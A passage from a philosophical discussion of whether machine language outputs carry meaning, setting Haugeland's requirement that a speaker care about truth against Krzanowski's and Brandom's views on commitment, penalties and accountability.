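But people don't always meet that standard either. Suppose an estate agent knows there is a nightclub downstairs but calls a flat quiet, and worries only about being caught. He still means that the flat is quiet, which is why his statement is a lie. Since his words have meaning even though he doesn't care about the truth, a machine's not caring can't by itself show that its statements mean nothing. Haugeland could reply, as he could about the patient, that the estate agent is at least capable of caring,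 but that would again raise the question of what this ability contributes.

Krzanowski denies that training on people's ratings supplies the commitment that understanding requires. Such training refines a model's output, but he holds that it doesn't make the model's states right or wrong for the model itself. He allows that a sufficiently complex organisation might in principle do this, but says nobody has explained how.

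For Brandom, a penalty alone would not be enough, because the machine could only receive it. The machine would also have to be able to contest a penalty by giving its evidence, and regain its points and authority when it was right. If it could also challenge people's statements, and they had to answer, it would both bear consequences for what it said and hold others to account. It would still need people to recognise its position, but it would not need to be alive or to feel anything.
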